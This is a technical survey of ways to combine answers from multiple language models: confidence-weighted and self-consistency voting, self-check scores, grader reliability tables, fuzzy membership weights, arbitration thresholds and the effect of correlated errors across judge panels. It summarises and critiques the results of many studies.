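*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) was an early system that weighted different models' answers by their stated confidence. It used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model first gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The models then read one another's responses and answer again, for up to three rounds or until all three agree. To show what convinces the other models, the prompts also include a few human-written explanations that had led those models to correct a mistake. A vote weighted by confidence gives the team's answer.

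The models tended to report high confidence whatever the question, so the system converts the reported numbers to a steeper scale:

| Reported confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

In a panel of three, the conversion can change which answer wins. With raw weights, one agent can outvote the other two only if its confidence exceeds their sum, which is impossible when both report more than 0.5. After the conversion, an agent that reports 1.0 outvotes two that report 0.85 and 0.75, with a weight of 1.0 against their combined 0.8.

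Chen, Saha and Bansal compared three voting rules on StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Voting rule | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76 | 83 |
| Raw confidence as weight | 78 | 84 |
| Rescaled confidence as weight | 79 | 85 |

The order is the same on both tests, but each test had only 100 questions, so the gains over majority voting are two or three questions. The rescaled weights also had an advantage because Chen, Saha and Bansal tried five scales and kept the one with the best results. The other four scored between 77 and 79 on StrategyQA and between 82 and 84 on GSM8K, where one of them did worse than majority voting.

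In another comparison on StrategyQA, the most confident agent's answer was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote and 79.0% for the vote weighted by rescaled confidence. This suggests that stated confidence was useful for adjusting the vote count but not for replacing it.

Most of ReConcile's advantage came from parts of its design other than confidence. Removing confidence from both the discussion and the vote lowered accuracy on StrategyQA from 79.0% to 77.7%. Removing the human explanations lowered it to 74.5%, and using ChatGPT for all three agents lowered it to 72.2%. By the third round of discussion, the agents agreed on every question, so any voting rule would have given the same answer.

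### Weighting the samples of one model

Accuracy weights are useless for repeated samples of one model because the samples are equally accurate. Confidence weights might still help, since a model can score one of its solutions higher than another. A majority vote among samples of one model is usually called self-consistency, and *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) calls the confidence-weighted version Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC).

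In CISC, the model scores each of its own solutions, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Softmax divides each score by a constant T, known as the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for all solutions. CISC then selects the answer with the largest total weight.

T determines how easily confidence can override the vote count. Suppose three samples answer A with a confidence of 0.6 each, and two answer B with 0.9 and 0.8. A wins with 54% of the weight when T = 1, but B wins with 71% when T = 0.2. As T grows, the method approaches a plain count, and as T approaches zero, the most confident sample's answer wins regardless of the count. *VecCISC* (2026), a later version, chooses T by trying a grid of values. It also uses a separate critic model to score solutions, and groups similar solutions so that the critic reads only representative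 ones.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* points out that a vote could reach 90% accuracy with fewer than ten samples if right answers weighed twice as much as wrong ones. For a model that is right 60% of the time on a two-way question, seven samples would be enough. Without weights, a vote of seven is right 71% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 40 samples. However, the weighted figures assume that every right answer outweighs every wrong one. If confidence scores were that reliable, a system could skip the vote and take the most confident of the seven answers, which would be right 99.8% of the time. Real scores for right and wrong answers overlap, so the gain is smaller.

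*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) calculates confidence from token probabilities. Its method, DeepConf, can average confidence over a whole reasoning trace, but the average may hide a single doubtful step in a long solution. Other versions score a trace by its least confident stretch of text, the least confident tenth of its stretches, or its ending. DeepConf then weights the traces' votes by confidence, using either all the traces or only the most confident 10% or 90%. One variant sets a confidence threshold from an initial batch of traces and saves computation by stopping any later trace that falls below it. The paper compares these votes with plain majority votes among as many as 512 traces.

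Discarding low-confidence traces improves the average quality of the votes but leaves fewer of them. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) tested DeepConf with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reports lower scores for keeping only the most confident tenth of traces than for weighting every trace by confidence. In one setting on GSM8K, the scores were 26.2% with the top tenth and 33.0% with every trace.

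DeepConf also had little effect on agents that operate websites. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) drew ten samples and tried several DeepConf variants. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, the best variant completed 43.8% of the tasks, compared with 43.2% for majority voting. On a second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the variants scored between 18.3% and 24.7%, while a model that arbitrated among the proposed actions scored 27.4%.

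### Two favourable results

Zhang and colleagues obtained a larger gain with stated confidence. They sampled a small commercial model, gpt-4.1-nano, 16 times for each question in their eight classification tasks. A plain vote count was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when the model labelled each answer "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" and the vote weighted these as 3, 2 and 1. It reached 78.3% when the model instead gave a number from 0 to 10. The numbers varied more than the labels, so the votes differed more in weight.

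In this comparison, the prompt for the plain count did not ask for confidence, so the three figures come from three different sets of answers, and part of the gain could come from the change of prompt. That is somewhat less likely because asking the 30 open models for confidence did not change their accuracy. A cleaner test would count the same answers with and without the weights. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a small illustration and recommend checking stated confidence on held-out questions before relying on it.

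Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, did compare weighted and unweighted votes for each model they trained. They started from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and trained it to have more useful confidence. Their method, RLCM, works as follows:

1. It cuts a reasoning trace at several points and makes the model answer immediately from each point, several times over. The share of right answers measures how promising the reasoning is so far.
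2. A probe on the model's activations learns to predict that share.
3. The model earns a reward for a right final answer, plus a small bonus for the gap between the probe's average confidence at promising points and at unpromising ones.

The bonus rewards discrimination directly, because it depends on the gap and not on whether the confidence values match the true frequencies. The table compares RLCM with two other training methods. GRPO rewards only right answers, and its confidence, like RLCM's, comes from a probe. RLCR also rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches its correctness. The figures are average percentage accuracies across the benchmarks.

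| Training method | Single answer | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | 62.7 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| GRPO | 62.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| RLCR | 58.9 | 68.3 | 67.5 |

With RLCM, plain voting was 10.6 points more accurate than a single answer, and weighting the votes by confidence added another 1.5 points. With GRPO, the weights added 0.4 points, and with RLCR they lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. RLCR is meant to improve calibration, but it was poorly calibrated here. Its calibration error on the mathematics benchmarks averaged 0.189, all from overconfidence, compared with 0.091 for RLCM. Its stated confidence values also fell in a narrow range, so the weights differed little. Wang and colleagues show that training can make confidence more useful in a vote, though most of the benefit still comes from counting votes.

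### Scores that mislead

A self-check can be worse than no signal. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 12,032 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark 128 times. They divided the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight and took the most common answer in each group as its vote. Of these votes, 35.4% were right. They then tested how well different scores predicted whether a group's vote was right.

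| Score | AUROC | Votes right in the top-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group (entropy) | 0.705 | 58.8% |
| Self-check, averaged over eight samples | 0.614 | 51.4% |
| Self-check, not averaged | 0.472 | 32.1% |

The unaveraged self-check did slightly worse than chance, and the votes it rated highest were right less often than average. Sakai, Song and Larson suggest that the sampling temperature of 1.5 made the text too random, and that such a small model rates its own fluent mistakes as correct.

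They based their voting rule on agreement within the groups instead. A group whose eight samples agree keeps most of its vote for its own answer. A divided group passes more of its vote to groups with similar reasoning text, which pass on part of what they receive, until every share of a vote is assigned to an answer. This delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. On the 8,099 questions where no answer had the support of at least 12 groups, it corrected 366 of the majority's errors and introduced 185 new ones.

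The comparison probably overstates the benefit of delegation. The majority vote scored every tie as an error and counted only the 16 group choices, ignoring whether a group had split eight to none or four to three. Delegation used these splits, but a direct count of all 128 samples would use them too and might recover some of the gain. The AUROC of 0.705 is also less impressive than it looks because it pools all the questions, and part of it must come from easy ones, on which most groups are unanimous and right.

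Agreement also fails when the model is consistently wrong. On one engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one. The samples agreed more closely in the groups that were wrong, so the rule picked the wrong answer. The section on errors that agents share describes a polling study with another negative result for confidence.

Self-checks gave the opposite result in another experiment with the same model. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) took 100 solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, one tuned for chat and one not. Its self-check prompts the model to write a tick or a cross, and the score compares the probabilities of the two. This score was the most reliable of the four weights tested. It was also the best at ranking right solutions above wrong ones within a single question, which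 a vote needs.

The two experiments differ in subject matter, the wording of the check and sampling temperature, which was 0.7 for the mathematics problems. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. A self-check that worked on one task may therefore not work on another, even with the same model.

Cheng and colleagues also found that scores based on the likelihood of the text can let one solution dominate the vote. One of these, which they call the power score, is the probability of the entire text raised to the fourth power. Suppose two solutions are each 200 word-pieces long, and their probabilities per word-piece have geometric means of 0.90 and 0.89. The first text is about nine times as probable as the second, so its weight is about 7,600 times as large. No majority among 100 solutions can overcome that. The vote in effect picks the single most probable text, and the power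 score's accuracy collapsed on the version without chat tuning.

The power score can be good enough to compare two candidate solutions and still be too extreme to serve as a voting weight. In one sampling method, the model repeatedly rewrites part of its solution, and the score helps decide whether to keep the old version or the new one. This method raised the accuracy of a single answer from 48.8% to 54.0% for the model version without chat tuning.

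Although the paper's subtitle presents the work as hallucination mitigation, Cheng and colleagues checked only whether the final answer matched the key.

### Ratings from graders

A system can keep a record of how other agents have rated an agent's past answers, instead of asking the agent to rate its own. *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model graders to score each agent's past answers from −100 to 100, with a margin of uncertainty. The averages form a table of each agent's reliability by subject. For each new question, an aggregating model reads this table and all the agents' answers, then writes a combined answer.

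The table works much like the accuracy weights in the previous section, except that a model can have a strong record in mathematics and a weak one in biology. The table cannot show whether a particular mathematics answer is a guess.

Yao and colleagues tested Roundtable Policy with nine models on ScienceEval, a set of science questions in nine subject areas. Language models also graded the results. Roundtable Policy improved scores by 13.0% over the average single model. A majority vote improved them by 5.0%, slightly more than the 3.7% from a confidence-weighted vote. Roundtable Policy still beat majority voting when four other models did the grading, which makes it less likely that its advantage came from one set of graders preferring its style.

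The reliability records had to be accurate to help. With only one round of past grades, the combined answers scored lower than the average single model, but they improved steadily with more rounds. The method also failed on biology, where it scored 47.6, below eight of the nine individual models. Because the aggregating model writes a new answer, the 13.0% gain does not measure the effect of the weights alone. Mixture-of-Agents, which also uses a model to merge answers, gained 13.4% without reliability records, though it used almost three times as many tokens.

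### When most of the panel is wrong

The hardest test for confidence is a panel in which one agent is right and the rest agree on a wrong answer. A vote count must fail in that case, so the outcome depends entirely on the confidence signal. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up panels of seven agents, six of them faulty. The problem comes from Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how networked computers can reach agreement when some of them may send false messages.

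The CP-WBFT method has two stages. Each agent first compares its confidence with that of the agents it can communicate with, and adopts another agent's answer if that agent is more confident. The system then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters, using the number of supporters only to break ties. Suppose two agents give the answer 1 with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third gives the answer 2 with 0.8. Averaging the confidences favours 2, by 0.8 to 0.5, whereas adding them would favour 1, by 1.0 to 0.8.

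The agents worked on mathematics problems from GSM8K and on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous. The table gives the share of agents with the right answer before and after the procedure, in panels where every agent could see all the others.

| Source of confidence | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | GSM8K | 14.3% | 100% |
| Probe | XSTest | 14.3% | 100% |
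| Stated number | GSM8K | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Stated number | XSTest | 25.7% | 30.0% |

With the probe, the whole panel ended up with the right answer every time, even though only one agent in seven was right at the start. But Zheng and colleagues used only ten problems per task and chose ones that strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. Even before allowing for that selection, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The probe had also been trained on the same kinds of task, using answers known to be right or wrong. In separate tests, it correctly classified about 85% of GSM8K answers and over 90% of XSTest answers.

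In the GSM8K test, the "faulty" agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and the remaining one on GPT-4o-mini. Because 70% of the first answers were right, a majority vote could have done well on most of the problems, so the result does not show whether stated confidence helps when most agents are wrong. On XSTest, only about a quarter of the first answers were right, and stated confidence hardly helped. When the agents could communicate only along the branches of a tree, using stated confidence lowered the share of right answers from 20.0% to 8.6%.

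On ordinary panels, a rule that can let a lone expert overrule a mistaken majority also lets one overconfident agent override several good ones. In ReConcile, following the most confident agent was less accurate than a plain majority vote. An operator would need some reason to expect most of the panel to be wrong before choosing such a rule.

The results do not overturn the classical limit in Byzantine fault tolerance, under which a network can tolerate fewer than one third faulty members. That limit allows for members that lie in any way, while the faulty agents in this experiment were weaker models that reported their confidence normally. Where agents state their own confidence, one that always reported 1.00 would beat any honest agent that reported 0.95.

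## Degrees of membership and arbitration rules

A confidence score treats an answer as either right or wrong, but longer answers, such as summaries and case reports, are often right in some places and wrong in others. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, can express this partial correctness as a number. A system can use these numbers to weight each agent's output. It can also settle conflicts by setting thresholds for when one agent may overrule another.

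### What a degree of membership measures

A fuzzy set contains each item to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains an item or does not. A membership function assigns the degree. Castronovo, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Operations For Assessment of Experts’ Weight In Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, use membership functions of two common shapes. A triangular function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, while a trapezoidal one stays at 1 over a range of values before it falls. A text cannot have too much support from its source, so a function for "well supported" needs only the rising side and the flat top.

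Suppose this function gives a text a degree of 0 if the source backs 40% of its claims or fewer and 1 if the source backs 90% or more, rising linearly in between. A reader checks all twelve claims in a summary and finds that the source backs nine, or 75%. The summary's degree of membership is (75 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.7, which means it is largely but not wholly supported. The probability that it is entirely supported is zero, because the reader found three unsupported claims.

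If an agent's summaries are entirely true 70% of the time, an unchecked summary from it has a 0.7 probability of containing no false claims, whereas every summary like the checked one contains some unsupported claims. A publisher who cannot print a single unsupported sentence should prefer the unchecked summary, but a reader who wants only the gist might prefer the checked one, because the unchecked one could be badly wrong.

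A degree of membership therefore cannot replace a probability in a formula such as the log-odds weight. It also does not predict how often something will happen, so one cannot calibrate it in the usual way.

### From evidence to a weight

An arbiter could weight each agent's output by source support, consistency and expertise in four steps:

1. It measures all three. Support is the share of the output's claims that the source backs, consistency is the share of repeated runs in which the agent gives the same answer, and expertise is the agent's past accuracy in the subject.
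2. It converts each measurement into a degree. "Well supported" rises from 0 at 40% to 1 at 90%, as before. "Consistent" rises from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100%, and "expert" from 0 at 50% to 1 at 90%.
3. It applies a rule: if the output is well supported and consistent, and the agent is expert, then trust the output. A common way to compute "and" in fuzzy logic is to take the minimum, so the lowest of the three degrees becomes the weight.
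4. It takes a weighted vote.

Suppose three agents read a lease and say whether the tenant may leave early. The table lists each agent's degrees of support, consistency and expertise, in that order.

| Agent | Answer | Support | Consistency | Past accuracy | Degrees | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | 90% | 80% | 0.40, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | Yes | 55% | 80% | 70% | 0.30, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.30 |
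| C | No | 85% | 90% | 80% | 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.75 |

"Yes" wins a head count by two to one, but "no" wins the weighted vote by 0.75 to 0.70.

If "well supported" starts to rise at 30% instead of 40%, the weights of A and B increase to 0.50 and 0.42, while C's stays at 0.75 because expertise is its lowest degree. "Yes" now wins by 0.92 to 0.75, although the evidence is the same.

The result also depends on how the arbiter computes "and". Castronovo and colleagues list several alternatives to the minimum, including multiplying the degrees. With multiplication, "no" wins by 0.54 to 0.33, and it still wins if "well supported" starts at 30%. If the arbiter averages the three degrees instead, "yes" wins by 1.12 to 0.82, because consistency and expertise can then make up for weak support.

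Fuzzy logic does not determine which of these settings is right. Log-odds weights are optimal if the assumptions about the agents' errors hold, but weights from hand-drawn membership functions have no comparable guarantee. A designer could choose the settings by testing them on questions with known answers, then check whether small changes to the settings reverse the result.

The rules may also reflect preferences that have little to do with accuracy. Castronovo and colleagues used fuzzy rules to weight four language models by multilingual performance, computing requirements and whether they were open source, and the ranking changed when the rules changed. An organisation may have good reasons to prefer open-source models, but openness does not make a particular answer more likely to be right.

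A language model can supply some of the measurements. In *DiscoUQ* (2026), a model reads the reasoning of five disagreeing agents and scores, from 0 to 1, how far the majority and the minority cite the same evidence. Letting a model make the final decision is riskier. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested how models choose between conflicting text summaries, numerical observations and tool outputs. The models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable.

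Models can also fail to apply fuzzy rules correctly. *Fuzzy logic in large language models* (Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand, 2026) describes a test of six models in which only one fully followed the rules. It is safer to let a model supply measurements and have ordinary code do the arithmetic.

### Thresholds and margins

A weighted vote picks a winner even when the totals are as close as 0.75 and 0.70. An arbitration rule can require a larger margin. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) applies such a rule to faults in rotating machinery. A simple statistical classifier first estimates the probability of each fault from vibration measurements. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can process images, then receives the measurements, a set of charts and the classifier's diagnosis. The language model's confidence is the share of its repeated samples that give the same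 diagnosis.

After calibrating both confidence scores, the system applies these rules:

- If the two diagnoses agree and the higher confidence reaches a minimum, the system accepts the diagnosis.
- If they disagree, the language model overrules the classifier, provided that its confidence reaches the minimum and exceeds the classifier's by a set margin.
- In all other cases the system abstains, and a person reviews the case or collects more data.

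Wu does not give the minimum or the margin, so this example assumes 70% and 20 percentage points. In one of the paper's cases, the classifier diagnosed a gear fault with 46.6% confidence and the language model diagnosed looseness with 85%. The gap is 38.4 points, so the system accepts the language model's diagnosis, which was correct. If the classifier's confidence had been 75%, the gap would have been 10 points and the system would have abstained. It would also abstain if the classifier were 95% confident and the language model 60%, because the rules never select the classifier's diagnosis when the two disagree.

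A majority vote cannot settle a conflict between two sources, so a system with only two needs another rule. Agreement between the classifier and the language model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the language model receives the classifier's diagnosis before producing its own. If it tends to follow that diagnosis, it will repeat some of the classifier's mistakes.

The classifier alone was right 67.1% of the time, a neural network trained on the same task 79.3%, and the full system 95.7%. These figures do not show how much the arbitration rule contributed, because Wu did not test the language model alone, and it may be much better at diagnosis than the classifier. The paper also gives no abstention rate and does not explain how declined cases were counted in the 95.7%. The test set had only about 210 samples, and the paper describes the data as coming from a real industrial environment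 in one place and as simulated in another.

### Calling in another agent

*Emotion meets coordination* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2026) handles strong disagreement by changing the weights instead of abstaining. Its system detects emotions in social media posts. One agent looks for emotional words and emojis, and another interprets the context, including sarcasm. Each gives every emotion a score between 0 and 1, and the system averages the two scores, giving more weight to the more certain agent.

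In the basic form of this weighting, a completely certain agent gets only twice the weight of one that gives a score of 0.5. If the two scores for an emotion differ by more than a threshold, another agent uses both scores and their uncertainty to set new weights. Dong and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and found that 0.5 worked best.

One of their examples is the post "I'm thrilled my boss made me stay late again." The word-focused agent chose joy with 83.2% confidence, and the context-focused agent chose anger with 74.1%. The system correctly chose anger, whereas a rule that always took the more confident agent's answer would have chosen joy. Under a rule like Wu's, with the context-focused agent in the language model's role, the system would have abstained.

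On a benchmark that includes sarcastic posts, removing the agent that resolves disagreements lowered macro-F1 from 74.8% to 71.5%. Macro-F1 balances missed labels against false ones and counts every category equally. Accuracy on the cases where the two agents disagreed fell from 82.1% to 75.4%. The resolving agent seems to help, but Dong and colleagues trained it on disagreements, so the gain reflects extra training as well as arbitration.

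The published formula puts the weighted average through a sigmoid, which turns any average between 0 and 1 into a score between 0.5 and 0.73. The reported 81.3% confidence in anger is outside that range, so the system probably used a different calculation, and anyone who rebuilds it from the formula may get different scores.

### Comparisons with majority voting

A fair test would apply membership weights and majority voting separately to the same answers from language-model agents, then compare how often each method chooses a correct answer. No such test appears to have been published. The two closest comparisons each lack part of this design.

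*F-DACE* (Dey, 2026) compared the rules on identical inputs with known right answers, but the inputs came from three statistical methods instead of language models. The task was to decide whether an action, such as a store promotion, has a beneficial effect. The paper's arbiter, also called F-DACE, gives each estimate a degree of precision, which rises from 0 when the estimate is half its standard error to 1 when it is 1.96 times its standard error. It also scores each estimate's validity as the lower of two diagnostic checks, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other.

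F-DACE weights each method's support for the action by precision times validity, then multiplies the average by a score for how well the methods agree. It recommends the action if support for a positive effect is at least 0.65 and support for a negative one is below 0.35. Regardless of the totals, it abstains if it finds certain problems, such as a failed diagnostic check or two informative estimates that point in opposite directions.

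Dey ran 180 simulations, 30 in each of six conditions. The table shows how often each rule made a decision and how often it wrongly recommended the action, both as shares of all runs.

| Rule | Made a decision | False recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| F-DACE | 67.2% | 17.2% |
| Unanimity | 66.7% | 16.7% |

F-DACE made about half as many false recommendations as majority voting, but so did the simpler rule of acting only when all three methods agreed. F-DACE and this unanimity rule gave the same result in 179 of the 180 runs, and in the remaining one F-DACE made a false recommendation while the unanimity rule abstained. F-DACE therefore did better than majority voting because it was stricter, and the degrees of membership did not reduce errors further. Dey acknowledges this and defends the degrees for other reasons, such as showing users why the system abstained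 and letting them adjust the thresholds.

Of the 31 false recommendations that F-DACE made, 30 came from a condition in which an unmeasured factor caused all three methods to err. Every rule failed in all 30 of those runs. When all the sources make the same mistake, membership weights cannot reveal it, because the sources still agree.

Dey also applied the rules to sales data from 45 Walmart stores, where the right answers are unknown. Majority voting recommended three of five types of price markdown, while F-DACE recommended none. F-DACE also abstained on all five under 63 of 81 combinations of thresholds, but it recommended one or two under the other 18.

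*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) applied each rule to the same language-model outputs, but its task had no right answers. Models labelled each restaurant review ten times on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. One method averaged the labels and kept the fractions, while others, including a majority vote, gave only whole steps.

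Keeping the fractions produced about half as much random variation in the scores as rounding them did. All four London restaurants came out as "positive" with every model, so only the fractions could rank them. Rounding at every stage left at most two distinct overall scores. A system that uses graded judgments should therefore round them only at the end, although Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues measured whether the rankings were stable, not whether they were correct.

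### The evidence on hallucination

Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand reviewed 70 studies that combined fuzzy logic with language models, published between November 2022 and June 2026. They report accuracy gains of 1.5% to 3.0% and a "substantial" reduction in hallucination, but give no overall figure for that reduction.

The review found that 49 of the studies used no specific mechanism against hallucination. The most common mechanism, used in 19 studies, was fuzzy verification, which broadly means checking or revising outputs with graded scores. Twenty-three studies had no baseline for comparison, and only two compared a fuzzy method with a probabilistic one. Only three used any of the standard hallucination measures that the review looked for.

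Even the count of mechanisms is doubtful. The 19 studies classed as fuzzy verification include three on time-series forecasting, whose output is a set of numbers. The 49 classed as having no mechanism include one whose title describes a method for reducing hallucinated objects in models that interpret images. The review is a useful guide to what researchers have tried, but it does not establish that fuzzy logic reduces hallucination, and it offers no evidence that membership weights reduce it more than a majority vote does.

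## Errors that agents share

A vote can cancel only the mistakes that agents do not share. Agents can share mistakes by being wrong on the same questions, or by also giving the same wrong answer to those questions.

### The effective number of votes

The error correlation r measures how strongly two agents tend to fail on the same questions. Each agent's answer to a question is marked 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and r is the ordinary correlation between the two agents' marks. For example, two agents that are each wrong on 30% of questions would both be wrong on 9% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.391, they are both wrong on about 17%.

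Suppose k agents are each right with probability p, and every pair has the same error correlation r. The share of agents that are right varies from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives its variance as

p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r)

With n independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

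n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so they are worth 9/4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. A hundred such judges would be worth 2.52 votes, and adding more could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or 2.56.

The effective number describes how much the vote total varies and is not a count of the agents. Two panels of nine agents answering questions with two possible answers illustrate the difference. Each agent is right 72% of the time overall.

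- On the first panel, each agent is right 96% of the time on half the questions and 48% of the time on the other half.
- On the second panel, every agent is wrong on a tenth of the questions, and each is right 80% of the time on the rest.

In both panels, the agents answer any single question independently, their errors have a correlation of 0.286, and the effective number of votes is 2.7. Yet a majority vote is right 73% of the time on the first panel and 88% on the second, compared with 92% for nine fully independent agents. The majority's accuracy depends on how many questions most of the agents get wrong, which an average correlation does not show. The formula for the effective number also needs agents of similar accuracy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it gives a true ratio of variances only if the agents' errors have equal variance.

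In this example, the correlation arises only because some questions are harder than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič give the same explanation for the correlation between samples of a single model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. The paper also reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not solve the problem of correlated errors.

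### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all since overtaken by newer models. Kohli gave them 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. For these three datasets, the right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. In RewardBench, the models picked the better of two chatbot responses.

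Kohli also estimated how accurate the vote would be if the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. The estimate accounts for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed. The accuracy figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
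| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The best judge outperformed the panel on three of the four datasets. On MNLI, the panel led by two items out of 1,000, fewer than the 11 tied votes broken by an arbitrary rule.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, their unanimous labels would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, since the vote was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

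Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine judges missed the official answer on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which annotators disagreed most. But ambiguity does not explain all the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67, and RewardBench, whose answers do not depend on a poll of annotators, had a higher error correlation than MNLI.

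Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, models from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than models from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the effective number, to 1.94, and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

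Other panels have given similar figures. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), seven models were worth 2.58 votes and a separate three-model group was worth 1.79. *SLMJury* (2026) compared all ten three-judge panels that five small models can form. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts the ceiling for a pool of 13 judges at 1.4 to 2.0 votes, but it uses the correlation between the judges' scores instead of the correlation between their errors. Good judges should give similar scores to the same text, so those ceilings are probably too low.

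### Why the weights recovered so little

Kohli tested whether weighting the votes could close the gap between the accuracy of the majority vote and the accuracy estimated for independent judges. The best result from a standard method was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap. Weighting each judge by its accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets, even though Kohli used the answer key to set the weights.

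Accuracy weights could have had little effect on this panel, because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. If each vote counts in proportion to accuracy, the five weakest judges together still outweigh the four strongest, so the weights can break ties but cannot overturn a majority. Log-odds weights would barely change this, since the weights of the five weakest judges and those of the four strongest both total about 3.3. The test therefore shows little about panels that mix strong and weak agents, where the weights would differ more.

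The Dawid-Skene method relies partly on agreement, so shared errors can mislead it, and on MNLI it lowered accuracy to 70.7%.

Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations, giving less influence to judges whose errors resemble those of the others. These weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI they lowered accuracy to 86.2%, below that of the plain count. Kohli attributes the instability to overfitting to chance patterns in the items used to set the weights.

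Kohli concludes from these results that no weighting scheme can extract a third vote from a panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. This takes the effective number too literally. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and by Kohli's figures it would close 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The 11% limit applies only to the two standard methods on this panel.

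### The same wrong answer

When a question has more than two options, several agents can get it wrong but choose different wrong answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that voting can then succeed despite a substantial error correlation, so how often agents choose the same wrong answer also matters.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published results of two leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same option. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

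Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models.

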